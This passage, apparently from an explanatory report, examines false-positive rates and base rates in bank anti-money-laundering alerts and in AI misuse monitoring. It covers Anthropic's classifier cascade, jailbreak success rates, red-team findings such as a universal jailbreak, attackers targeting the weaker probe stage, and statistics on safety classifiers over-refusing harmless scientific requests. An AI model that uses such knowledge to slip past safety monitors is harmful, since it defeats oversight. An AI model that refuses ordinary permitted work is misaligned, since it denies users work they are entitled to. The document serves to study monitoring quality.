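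Multiplying the two rates gives one in 625, but that is not a reliable estimate of the share of alerts that were useful. The follow-up rate is a median, so it gives a bank that files 1,000 reports the same weight as one that files 100,000, and it omits banks that kept no record of inquiries. The participants all had at least roughly $50 billion in assets, so the survey covers no small banks or money transmitters. The institute, an advocacy group for banks, presented the survey as help for efforts to reform an "outdated and misaligned" system, and a low follow-up rate supports that case. Earlier in 2018, Baer had given the Senate Banking Committee a similar figure for one bank, which received follow-up requests on about 7% of its SARs, with a rate close to zero for reports of structuring.

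As with the Europol survey, a low follow-up rate does not show how many reports were mistaken. An investigator can use a SAR without contacting the bank, and an inquiry can clear the customer. Baer said the yield was low partly because no federal agency would prosecute most of the offenses in SARs. A bank can therefore report structuring correctly and never hear from the police.

The institute's survey also covered sanctions screening, in which banks compare customers and payments with government lists of people and organizations they are barred from dealing with. Here a bank can often find out whether a match is real by checking whether its customer is the person on the list. The median rate of true matches was 0.00004%, or four in ten million, and some banks found no true matches among their customers.

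### Published counts of AI misuse

Most kinds of figures that AI companies publish on misuse count the companies' responses to it. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. Anthropic reported 1.45 million for the second half, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. This sixteenfold rise in bans over a year doesn't necessarily mean that misuse grew as much, because the number of users, the company's ability to detect violations and its enforcement policy may all have changed. The bans also cover people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

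We cannot calculate a ban rate without the total number of accounts. It is also unclear how many bans were mistaken. Users appealed 398,000 times in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. If everyone wrongly banned had appealed and won, 99.6% of the bans would have been right. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the figure would be about 89%. Either figure would be far higher than the precision in the example above, perhaps because many bans concern fake accounts or blocked countries, which are easier to establish than a user's intentions.

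Counts for particular kinds of misuse are much smaller. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These are only a subset of its bans, so 832 is not an estimate of how many attackers used Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm, from cyber operations to biological misuse, through case studies of operations the company disrupted. The case studies show what determined users attempt but not how common such users are, because the company chose them from only the operations it had found.

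Reports of child sexual abuse are more systematic. According to *Trust & transparency*, OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such material. Anthropic made 15,079. As OpenAI explained in an earlier report, a company may file several reports about the same user or piece of content, so the totals don't show how many offenders there were. Most of Anthropic's reports came from matching files against known abuse images, which requires much less interpretation than deciding whether a chemistry question is dangerous.

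A scan of contractors' conversations shows how misleading it can be to treat every flag as a case of misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later had a Claude model check the chats for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately test a system's safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Contractors are not typical users, so this result does not apply to the public.

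### Messages, conversations and accounts

The base rate also depends on whether a company counts exchanges, conversations or accounts. Suppose the 10 million exchanges in the example came from 200,000 accounts with 50 exchanges each. If 100 different people each made one dangerous request, one account in 2,000 is involved in misuse. If two people made 50 dangerous requests each, one account in 100,000 is. The rate per exchange is the same in both cases. The rate per conversation would usually lie between the rates per exchange and per account, depending on how many dangerous requests a user makes in one sitting.

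The false-positive rate also changes. If each exchange has a 0.05% chance of a false flag, a harmless account with 50 exchanges has about a 2.5% chance of at least one false flag. If the company reviewed every flagged account, it would investigate about 4,900 innocent users. This assumes that false flags fall at random, but they probably cluster on people such as toxicologists. The company would then investigate fewer innocent users, but some of them repeatedly.

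Clustering can also help the company. If it reviewed only accounts with three or more flags, it would review about one innocent account in 400,000 because of random false flags, and it would almost certainly catch the two persistent misusers. It would miss all 100 people who asked once and anyone who spread dangerous requests over many accounts.

Some organized groups use many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes commercial services that give AI developers access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't sell it. The developers use Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Counting accounts would make that one operation look like more than 20,000 misusers. When Anthropic bans one account, the network opens another, so the number of bans can keep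 rising while the number of people behind the accounts stays the same.

### Estimating the base rate from random samples

A random sample of traffic avoids the main weakness of these counts because it does not depend on what a company's detectors caught. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) drew uniform random samples from ChatGPT traffic for an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dated August 2025 to March 2026, and had another AI model grade the final reply in each. For GPT-5.4, the grader found disallowed content about violent wrongdoing in 15.9 of every 100,000 replies, about non-violent wrongdoing in 11.4, and about extremism in 4.6.

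These are among the most useful public figures on the question, but they count replies that the model should not have given rather than all attempted misuse, so they leave out dangerous requests that ChatGPT refused. The rates also depend on how each model behaves. The rate for violent wrongdoing was 35.2 for the original GPT-5, more than twice the rate for GPT-5.4, while the rate for extremism rose from 0.1 to 4.6. Users' intentions are unlikely to have changed that much in a few months.

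A company has to choose whether to count refused requests as misuse. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested monitors on simulated AI agents and found that the monitors flagged a large share of users whose harmful request the agent was about to decline. Those flags are correct if misuse means an attempt, but they are false alarms if it means that the AI helped. A company that wants to find dangerous people needs the rate of attempts, which the OpenAI study does not provide.

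The study also left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's API, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so it may well have missed careful criminals.

Sampling error is a smaller problem for the more common categories. The GPT-5.4 sample contained roughly 700,000 replies, so a rate of 15.9 per 100,000 means about 111 cases, and the standard error is about 1.5 per 100,000. Rarer misuse needs much larger samples. If one conversation in 100,000 is misuse, a random sample of a million would contain about ten cases on average, but the count could easily be as low as four or as high as 17 by chance. With ten million conversations, the estimate would usually be within 20% of the true rate. Finding no misuse in a small sample is also weak evidence. When reviewers find none in n conversations, they can be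 about 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/n. A sample of 10,000 with no misuse would therefore be consistent with a rate thirty times as high as one in 100,000.

Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million. They suggest stratified sampling, which means drawing more of the conversations where problems are likely and then correcting for the oversampling. To measure misuse this way, a company could review a large share of the conversations its classifier scores as risky and a small random share of the rest. The random share is necessary because any misuse the classifier missed would be among the rest.

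The grader's own mistakes can matter more than the size of the sample. Graders raise false alarms too, so the rate they report is πr + (1 − π)f rather than π. Solving for the base rate gives:

π = (reported rate − f) / (r − f)

If the grader catches 90% of the bad replies and never flags a harmless one, the reported rate of 15.9 per 100,000 implies a true rate of about 17.7. If it catches the same share but also flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the true rate is only about 6.6, so the reported rate is more than twice the true one. To correct the estimate, people would have to check random samples of both the replies the grader flagged and those it passed.

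To establish how common misuse is, a company would need to count attempts at one defined kind of misuse in a random sample, per exchange or per account, with error bounds that covered both chance and the grader's mistakes. Even fairly wide bounds would be useful. If attempts occurred between 6.6 and 17.7 times per 100,000 exchanges, a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.05% false-positive rate would have a precision of between 11% and 24%. The company could then expect between three and eight false alarms for every correct alert.

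## Whether better detectors remove the false alarms

Raising a monitoring system's threshold cuts false alarms, but the system then misses more misuse. A better detector separates harmless cases from harmful ones more accurately, so it raises fewer false alarms while catching as much misuse as before. An announcement that false alarms fell doesn't show which of these happened unless it also gives the change in missed cases.

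### A rule for cash deposits

One of the crude rules that Baer complained about is simple enough to apply by hand. Every day, the software checks the past 21 days of each account and issues an alert if there were at least three cash deposits between $5,000 and $10,000. The bank can change the dollar range, the number of deposits or the length of the period.

Suppose a bakery takes about $8,000 in cash to the bank every Friday. The third deposit triggers an alert, and so does every later one, because the past 21 days always include three deposits. Unless the bank suppresses repeats, one honest shop produces about 50 alerts a year. A drug dealer who deposits $9,500 twice every three weeks never triggers the rule, although he deposits about $330,000 a year.

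Changing the rule's settings doesn't solve the problem. If the bank raises the lower limit to $9,000, the bakery stops triggering alerts, but so does a dealer who deposits $8,900 at a time. If both the bakery and a dealer deposit $8,000 every Friday, no setting can separate them, because the rule uses only the size and timing of deposits. To tell them apart, an analyst would want to know whether the takings rise before holidays, whether the account pays for flour and wages, and where the rest of the money goes.

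A rule with so few settings is also easy for criminals to work out. One who gets a call from the bank after a third deposit, but never after a second, can guess the limit and stay below it.

### Ranking alerts by risk

A machine-learning model can weigh many more facts about a customer at once. In the most common approach, supervised learning, a bank gives the model past cases that people have labeled, for example as reported or not reported. The model learns which combinations of facts went with each label. It then scores every new transaction or alert, and analysts start with the highest scores.

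Jullum and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Money Laundering Transactions with Machine Learning*, used data from DNB, Norway's largest bank, to build a model that estimates how likely a new transaction is to end in a report. The model used background information on senders and receivers, along with their earlier transactions. The researchers trained it on ordinary transactions that nobody had investigated, alerts that investigators had closed, and cases that the bank had reported. It outperformed the bank's existing approach. They also found that leaving closed alerts out of the training data, a common practice, could make a model worse. Closed alerts are mostly harmless cases that looked suspicious, so they can help a model learn to avoid false alarms. But the study tested how well the model predicted the bank's own decisions to report, so it does not show how many launderers either method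 missed.

A good ranking reduces the work only if the bank lets its analysts skip the alerts at the bottom. Suppose a bank's rules produce 1,000 alerts, 50 of which deserve a report, and a model places 45 of the 50 in the top half. If the bank closed the lower 500 alerts unread, its analysts would do half the work and precision would rise from 5% to 9%, but five real cases would go unreported. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 52% cut in false positives and leave out the missed cases.

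If the bank insists on keeping all 50 cases, it has to read down the list to the last of them. Some real cases look very ordinary, so the last might be number 900, and the model would then save only a tenth of the work. This is the practical problem with a "no SAR left behind" policy. The Wolfsberg Group would give up some of the old cases because the model may find more valuable ones.

A model's results also depend on which accounts it scores. If it only ranks the alerts that the rules produce, it can remove false alarms but can't find the dealer who deposits $9,500 twice every three weeks, because his account produces no alert. To find him, the model has to score all the bank's customers. The Wolfsberg Group points out that a rule corresponds to a known warning sign, whereas a model combines many kinds of risk, so its results are harder to explain. The bank therefore has to document what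 the model detects.

Redhead wrote that by 2021 better tuning, feedback within banks and new technology had "reportedly" reduced the number of low-value alerts. He expected further gains to be incremental and to vary between institutions. He thought the false alarms probably came from the task itself, because each bank was looking for criminal patterns only in its own data. A bank can notice that a customer's behavior has changed more easily than it can recognize a crime from its share of the transactions. He thought monitoring across many institutions would work better, and gave a joint system under development in the Netherlands as an example.

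Machine learning has improved a lot since then, so he may have underestimated what a model can do with a bank's data. But his point about missing data still holds. If a dealer spreads his deposits evenly over four banks, each bank has only a quarter of the evidence, however good its model is.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025, on artificial examples rather than past cases. The company started with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. For example, Anthropic says Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly restricted group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Language models then wrote the training examples, some following the rules and others breaking them.

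Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, describe an early version of the training data, which contained about 70,000 prompts. Half were attempts to obtain information about building biological weapons, and half were harmless. Claude models wrote all the prompts, and the researchers translated some into other languages and disguised some in ways that people use to get past safeguards.

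With this method, the company doesn't depend on analysts' past decisions. If it changes a rule, it can generate new examples and retrain the classifier. But the invented harmless prompts may not resemble what real users ask, so the classifier can still raise false alarms on real questions. The newer system's developers suggested training on data closer to real traffic and on examples written to teach the boundary between allowed and forbidden content.

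The first system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for Claude's reply. In Anthropic's tests, jailbreaks (attempts to get around the safeguards) succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The company also offered outsiders rewards for breaking the system, and they found one "universal" jailbreak, which works on many different dangerous questions. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and the share of queries that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal for every 260 queries. The newer system's developers wrote that these drawbacks had limited the first system's practical use.

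### A probe and a stronger classifier

The newer system replaced the two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt because some replies look harmless without the question they answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, this change more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it increased the computation needed for the safeguards by half. To reduce that computation, the researchers made the exchange classifier the second stage of a cascade, which in the final version starts with a probe.

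Claude writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the probe multiplies the model's activations by weights learned in training and adds up the results to get a score. A single odd token could push the score up, so the system uses a running average. In the earlier experiments by Cunningham and colleagues, each new average gave equal weight to the latest token's score and the previous average. If one token scored 0.9 after a series of zeros, the average would rise only to 0.45. Four consecutive tokens with that score would raise it to 0.84. The training method for the newer probe also heavily penalizes confident mistakes on harmless text, because one false flag cuts off the rest of an answer.

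The saving comes from how rarely the larger classifier has to run. If c₁ is the cost of the probe, c₂ the cost of the larger classifier and e the share of exchanges that the probe passes on, then the total cost per exchange is:

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

Cunningham and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that a probe uses 0.1% as much computing as the main model and a large classifier uses 25%. If the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, the two together would use about 1.5%, compared with 25% for running the classifier on every exchange.

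That 5.5% is the share the newer system's probe passed on when Anthropic ran it on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. This was a "shadow deployment", in which a system scores real traffic but doesn't act on the results. The whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would send about 55,000 to the stronger classifier, and the system would refuse about 500.

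More than 99% of the exchanges the probe flags therefore end in an ordinary answer. A bank would call that a false-positive rate above 99%, which is worse than the 70% to 95% Redhead reported for bank alerts. Most of the newer design's false alarms occur at this first stage, where they use only a little computing.

The low threshold at the first stage is also meant to limit how much misuse the probe misses. If the probe passes an exchange as harmless, the stronger classifier never examines it, and any misuse in it gets through. Cunningham and colleagues warned that attackers might concentrate on fooling the weaker detector for this reason. In the newer system, the final decision gives the probe's score a weight of 55% and the classifier's 45%, but only for exchanges that reach the second stage.

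OpenAI has used a similar arrangement for biology. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a fast model first decides whether a conversation is about biology, and if it is, a classifier that uses more compute looks for danger. This topic filter sends every biology student's questions to the second check, which is acceptable for the same reason.

### How much the refusal rate fell

Anthropic describes the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% reduction, but the improvement in refusals looks much smaller in the paper's own comparison. For that comparison, the researchers rebuilt the older design, which has separate classifiers for prompts and replies, and tested it alongside three newer designs.

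| Design | Refusals on real traffic | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

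The rebuilt older design refused 0.073% of queries, and the probe system refused 0.05%, about a third less. Most of the headline drop from 0.38% to 0.05% therefore came before the researchers changed the basic design. The probe system also refused a larger share of queries than either of the other new designs.

Thresholds may explain part of this. The researchers set the rebuilt system's thresholds so that it would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With a stricter or looser target, the same classifiers would have had a different refusal rate. Differences in traffic could also matter, because the designs protected different Claude models.

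The fairest way to compare detectors is to set them to the same false-alarm rate and see which stops more attacks. The researchers set each detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, then tested it on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people who had tried to obtain dangerous information. The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the smallest classifier and almost as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, with almost no extra computing. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone. Anthropic used these improvements mainly to lower costs and resist attacks rather than to reduce refusals further. Live testing was still necessary because the recorded attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe.

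### What the testers found

In the live tests, Anthropic invited people to try to make Claude answer eight dangerous questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a checklist. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many items as an answer from a model without safeguards. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

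Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no method that worked on all eight questions. Testers found four such methods for the rebuilt older system, after an average of 27 hours each.

One vulnerability is too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the probe system had been as easy to break as the rebuilt older one, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Even that calculation treats the attempts as independent, although testers often refine the same idea repeatedly. The three newer designs together provide stronger evidence. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts on them, less than half the older system's rate.

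The result also depends on who does the testing. Nobody in the reward program found a universal jailbreak for the cascade that used a small classifier instead of a probe, but experts outside the program found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

### What a low refusal rate leaves out

A refusal rate doesn't measure how many refusals were correct. A system that refused 500 exchanges in a million at random would have the same 0.05% rate as Anthropic's. If one exchange in 100,000 is misuse, fewer than 2% of the refusals might be correct, as in the earlier example. Anthropic's blog post describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. To find the precision, reviewers would have to read a random sample of the refused exchanges and decide which broke the rules.

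The refusal rate is even less useful for estimating missed cases, since a classifier that never flagged anything would have a rate of zero. Red-teaming shows how much work a skilled attacker needs to break the system, but not what share of real misuse gets through, because real users may ask different questions, have less skill or spend months on the problem.

Refusals can also fall mostly on a small group of users, which an average rate does not show. The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Suppose one exchange in a thousand came from a toxicologist or a similar specialist, and half of all refusals fell on those exchanges. At an overall refusal rate of 0.05%, the system would refuse a quarter of those specialists' requests, while most other users would never notice.

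The published rates also apply to only one model at one time. The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so another model would need its own probe, and Anthropic would have to measure the new probe's errors. Users may also ask a newer model different questions.

### OpenAI's classifier for abuse images

OpenAI published a more complete comparison in November 2026, when it released a classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Companies can find known images by matching them against stored digital fingerprints, but this doesn't work for new images. The classifier estimates whether a new image shows abuse, and OpenAI offers it free to approved organizations.

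OpenAI tested its new CSAM detection tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the tool would flag 48% fewer images than its existing one while finding roughly the same number of abusive images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). This is a better claim than a fall in alerts alone because it also covers the number of abusive images found. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, the new one would flag 520 with the same number of abusive images among them. Its precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive, would be about 1.9 times as high (1,000/520), which OpenAI rounds to "about twice".

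The number of false alarms removed depends on each tool's precision, which the announcement doesn't give. The table shows three possibilities, assuming both tools find the same number of abusive images.

| Precision of old tool | Precision of new tool | False flags per 1,000 old flags | False flags with new tool | Reduction in false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 990 | 510 | 48% |
| 10% | 19% | 900 | 420 | 53% |
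| 40% | 77% | 600 | 120 | 80% |

At least about 48% of the old tool's flags were wrong. If the share had been much lower, the new tool would have had to find more abusive images than it flagged, which is impossible. This minimum is the same whether the new tool was wrong on almost none of its flags or nearly all of them.

Three companies that tested the classifier early reported results, but each measured something different. At fal, which runs image- and video-generating models for developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse images. This measures precision for those flags only, and including lower-confidence flags would probably reduce it. At invideo AI, which makes a video-generating tool, one flagged case in four led to a ban. A ban records the company's decision, much as a SAR records a bank's, and a case without one was not necessarily a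 false alarm. SafetyKit, which sells content-moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. That figure is recall, so it doesn't show how many harmless drawings the classifier flagged.

OpenAI also published a model card, which describes how the classifier works and how well it performs. In *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), ROOST welcomed the card for explaining why precision on test data can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. ROOST develops free safety software and worked with OpenAI to build the classifier into its review tool, so it has an interest in the launch. According to ROOST, organizations must have a way to review flagged images and report abuse before they can get OpenAI's approval. So people still have to check the flags, even with the better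 detector.

The card also reports which abusive images the classifier misses. Its main signal flagged 61.3% of the abusive test images tagged "Black", compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, according to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. The signal therefore missed about 39% of the images in the Black group, two and a half to four times the share it missed in the others. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. ROOST adds that the classifier was weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI had not tested it on video.

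Two detectors can find equally many images while missing different children, so a total such as "roughly the same number of abusive images" cannot show these differences. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the figures and want it to investigate the cause. Other developers of such classifiers do not publish model cards, so outsiders cannot tell whether their products do better.

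## How alert thresholds are set and what each error costs

Even a very good detector only produces a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be before the bank or the AI company acts. The right threshold depends on how much harm results from acting against an innocent person and how much results from leaving real misuse alone.

### A threshold based on costs

Suppose a system gives each case a probability p of being misuse. Write C_FP for the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and C_FN for the cost of a miss (a false negative). Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

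p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, perhaps by taking a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and a miss does 999, the threshold for acting is a 1/1,000, or 0.1%, chance of misuse. If a false alarm actually does 50 units of harm, because an innocent customer loses an account, the threshold is 50/1,049, or about 4.8%. A case with a 1% chance of being misuse is worth acting on under the first threshold but not the second.

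The best threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 999, it is worth raising up to 999 false alarms to catch one more case. If a false alarm costs 50, the limit is about 20. A good threshold can therefore produce a large share of false alarms. The banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey filed one report for every 25 alerts. If those reports were the only benefit, reviewing all the alerts would still be worthwhile as long as a miss cost more than 24 times as much as a needless review. But one in 25 is an average, and the formula applies to the least suspicious cases the system flags. A bank with a good average can still spend much of its time on alerts that are almost always false alarms.

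The formula also assumes that acting prevents all the harm. If it prevents only a share s, the threshold becomes C_FP / (C_FP + s × C_FN). If C_FP is 1 and C_FN is 999, a report that stops the crime one time in ten is worth filing only when p is above about 1%.

### Turning scores into probabilities

The formula requires a real probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. A score is well calibrated if it matches how often exchanges with that score turn out to be misuse. For example, about 2% of the exchanges that score 2% should be misuse.

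Classifiers often give scores that are far too high for real traffic because developers train them on artificial mixtures of harmful and harmless prompts. Half the prompts in the early Anthropic training data described above were harmful, so a classifier trained on such data learns to treat misuse as common. With an evenly split training set, a company can correct the score by converting it to odds and multiplying by the actual odds of misuse in unscreened traffic. The table shows the result if one exchange in 100,000 is misuse.

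| Classifier's score | Corrected probability of misuse |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001% |
| 99% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 1% |
| 99.99% | 9% |

An exchange that scores 99% barely reaches the 0.1% threshold, and one that scores 99.9% is still well short of 4.8%. Small differences near the top of the scale matter a lot, so a company that chose 99% as its cutoff because it sounded cautious could be flagging people on very weak evidence.

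The correction works only if the training examples resemble real misuse and real harmless requests. To check, reviewers can read a random sample of exchanges at each score level and count the cases of misuse. This takes a lot of reading when misuse is rare. If its true probability is 0.1%, even 10,000 exchanges would contain only about ten cases.

A detector can be well calibrated and still be useless. One that gave every exchange a score of 0.001% would be perfectly calibrated at this base rate but would find nobody. A score can also be right on average but wrong for particular groups. For example, half the exchanges that score 1% might come from toxicologists, almost none of whom mean harm, and half from other users, 2% of whom do. The average would be correct, but the company would treat the toxicologists as far more dangerous than they are.

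### Who pays for each error

People who set thresholds tend to weigh the consequences for themselves or their employers. A bank pays its analysts to review an alert, but if it needlessly closes an account, the customer suffers most of the harm. If the bank misses a launderer, it mainly risks a fine and doesn't suffer the crimes that the launderer finances.

Suppose a bank is deciding whether to close 1,000 accounts, and each customer has a 1% chance of being a launderer, so about ten are guilty. The bank counts a cost of 1 unit for each wrongly closed account, so closing them all costs it 990 units and avoids misses worth 9,990. If each innocent customer also loses 49 units, the total cost is 49,500. Closing the accounts looks worthwhile to the bank, even though it costs society about five times what it saves.

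Baer made a similar complaint about the government on behalf of the large banks. He said the expense of checking customers makes it hard for banks to offer cheap accounts to people on low incomes, which helps check cashers and other costly alternatives survive. In his view, bank examiners and prosecutors ignore this effect when they press banks to do more, and the officials who care about it play no part in examining banks.

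A bank can also set its threshold too high if its managers ignore harm to other people. If managers think regulators will never discover a missed case, they save money by hiring fewer analysts and reviewing fewer alerts, while the victims of crime bear the consequences. Large fines have the opposite effect, so a bank's threshold can be too low or too high depending on whether its managers worry more about fines or the cost of reviewing alerts.

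AI companies probably face the same temptations. When a company wrongly refuses a request, it might lose some goodwill or a subscription, but a researcher could lose a day's work. If the company misses someone who is planning an attack, the victims suffer most of the harm.

### Testing just above and just below the threshold

Most bank rules don't produce probabilities, so banks test their thresholds by sampling. Redhead found that institutions were increasingly using "above-the-line" and "below-the-line" tests, which show how many alerts a different threshold would produce and how good those alerts would be. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* advises institutions with large transaction volumes to consider both kinds of test, partly to reduce false alarms.

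To test the rule that flags cash deposits of $7,000 or more, the bank could have investigators review 200 deposits between $7,000 and $7,500, which trigger alerts, and 200 between $6,500 and $7,000, which don't. If 20 deposits in the lower group warrant a report, the bank is ignoring deposits with a 10% chance of being suspicious, and it should probably lower the threshold. If none in the lower group and only one in the upper group warrant a report, the bank may be able to raise the threshold and give analysts more time for better alerts.

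These samples estimate p in the cost formula for the cases the bank is least sure about, but they have to be large. If investigators find nothing in 200 deposits, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. A bank that wanted to act on any rate above 0.1% would have to review about 3,000 deposits and find nothing before it could safely leave such deposits alone.

The tests also depend on investigators' opinions of what deserves a report. Redhead wrote that there is no accredited "right answer" when a bank sets up its rules, because the authorities seldom explain which information they want or whether past reports helped. One specialist told him it could feel like "a shot in the dark". Approaches also vary by country, as American banks tend to use many rules with wide limits, while Swiss banks choose their targets more narrowly.

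Banks usually review their settings one to four times a year. Specialists told Redhead that the technical work could take less than a month but that getting approval could take another two or three months. Criminals can change their methods in the meantime.

A below-the-line test can find people who stay just under a limit. The drug dealer who makes two deposits of $9,500 every three weeks would appear in a test that lowered the required number of deposits from three to two. But no test of a cash rule will find a launderer who uses checks, so a bank also has to examine the transactions that none of its rules cover.

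### U.S. Bank's alert caps

U.S. Bank tested activity below its alert thresholds, found that it was missing suspicious activity, and then stopped testing. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from at least 2009 until July 2014 the bank set its monitoring software to produce a certain number of alerts each month. It had 22 rules and capped the alerts from the six that produced the most. The caps let the bank employ fewer investigators. As late as 2012, it had 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. An employee noted that the number of alerts staff handled depended increasingly on "staffing levels" and called this "a risk item".

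Between 2007 and April 2012, U.S. Bank had investigators review samples of alerts that fell just below the limits. In November 2011 its staff found that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in these tests over the past year had led to a SAR. By the cost formula, ignoring such cases makes sense only if a needless review costs at least as much as a missed report. The banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey, by comparison, filed reports on about 4% of the alerts they reviewed. The standards for filing may have differed, but U.S. Bank was ignoring cases roughly twelve times as likely to lead to a report as an ordinary alert at the surveyed banks.

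Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank ended the tests in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that it did so because the tests kept revealing the problem. The head of the bank's anti-money-laundering program had warned in 2009 that a regulator could easily argue that the bank should review more alerts because of the tests. He described his staff as "stretched dangerously thin". When employees prepared a presentation on the program's weaknesses for the chief executive in 2013, the chief compliance officer removed the references to the caps.

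Besides capping alerts, the bank blocked repeat alerts on an account for 90 days after the first, however suspicious the new activity was and even if the earlier alert had led to a SAR. Suppressing repeats makes sense for a bakery that deposits $8,000 every Friday, but applying the policy to every account also leaves launderers unmonitored for three months. A limited review of three rules found that the policy had suppressed about 6,900 alerts worth investigating. In a separate review of wire transfers, the bank had checked fewer than 100 of the more than 57,000 customers who had triggered alerts, although some of the 57,000 may have been duplicates.

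When the bank later reviewed part of the period, it filed 1,528 late SARs on more than $318 million in activity it had missed by suppressing alerts. Other failures brought the total to more than 2,000 late SARs on transactions worth over $700 million. FinCEN set the bank's penalty at $185 million and also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000.

An AI company could make the same mistake by adjusting its classifier to keep refusals at a fixed share of live traffic. If misuse doubled, the company would have to raise its threshold to stay within the limit, and more misuse would get through. The 0.1% refusal target in *Constitutional Classifiers++* avoids this problem because it is measured on WildChat, a fixed collection of conversations, so the threshold doesn't rise when users start behaving worse. The target still reflects a choice about how many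 refusals are acceptable, so the company should also sample exchanges that score just below the threshold.

### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

TD Bank's main problem was that its software never examined most transactions. When it pleaded guilty in 2024, the bank admitted in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* that it had monitored only about 8% of its transaction volume from January 2018 to April 2024, leaving about $18.3 trillion unmonitored. It left out most checks and all domestic transfers through the automated clearinghouse, the network that carries wages and bill payments between American banks. If launderers had used every kind of transaction in proportion to its volume, even a perfect detector would have caught only about 8% of their activity.

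Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. Senior executives had enforced a "flat cost paradigm", meaning that budgets, including the anti-money-laundering budget, should not grow from year to year.

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes how TD Bank monitored payments on Zelle, a service for sending money to other people, with rules designed for wire transfers. (TD Bank neither admitted nor denied the parts of the order that went beyond its guilty plea.) Customers could send up to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days through Zelle. One rule produced an alert only if an account received at least $10,000 in five business days, so a single sender could trigger it only by using a whole month's allowance in a week. The bank expected these rules to produce fewer than ten alerts a month. In 2021 an analyst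 investigating possible human trafficking found that many of the accounts had used Zelle and similar services, but no automated alert had flagged the activity.

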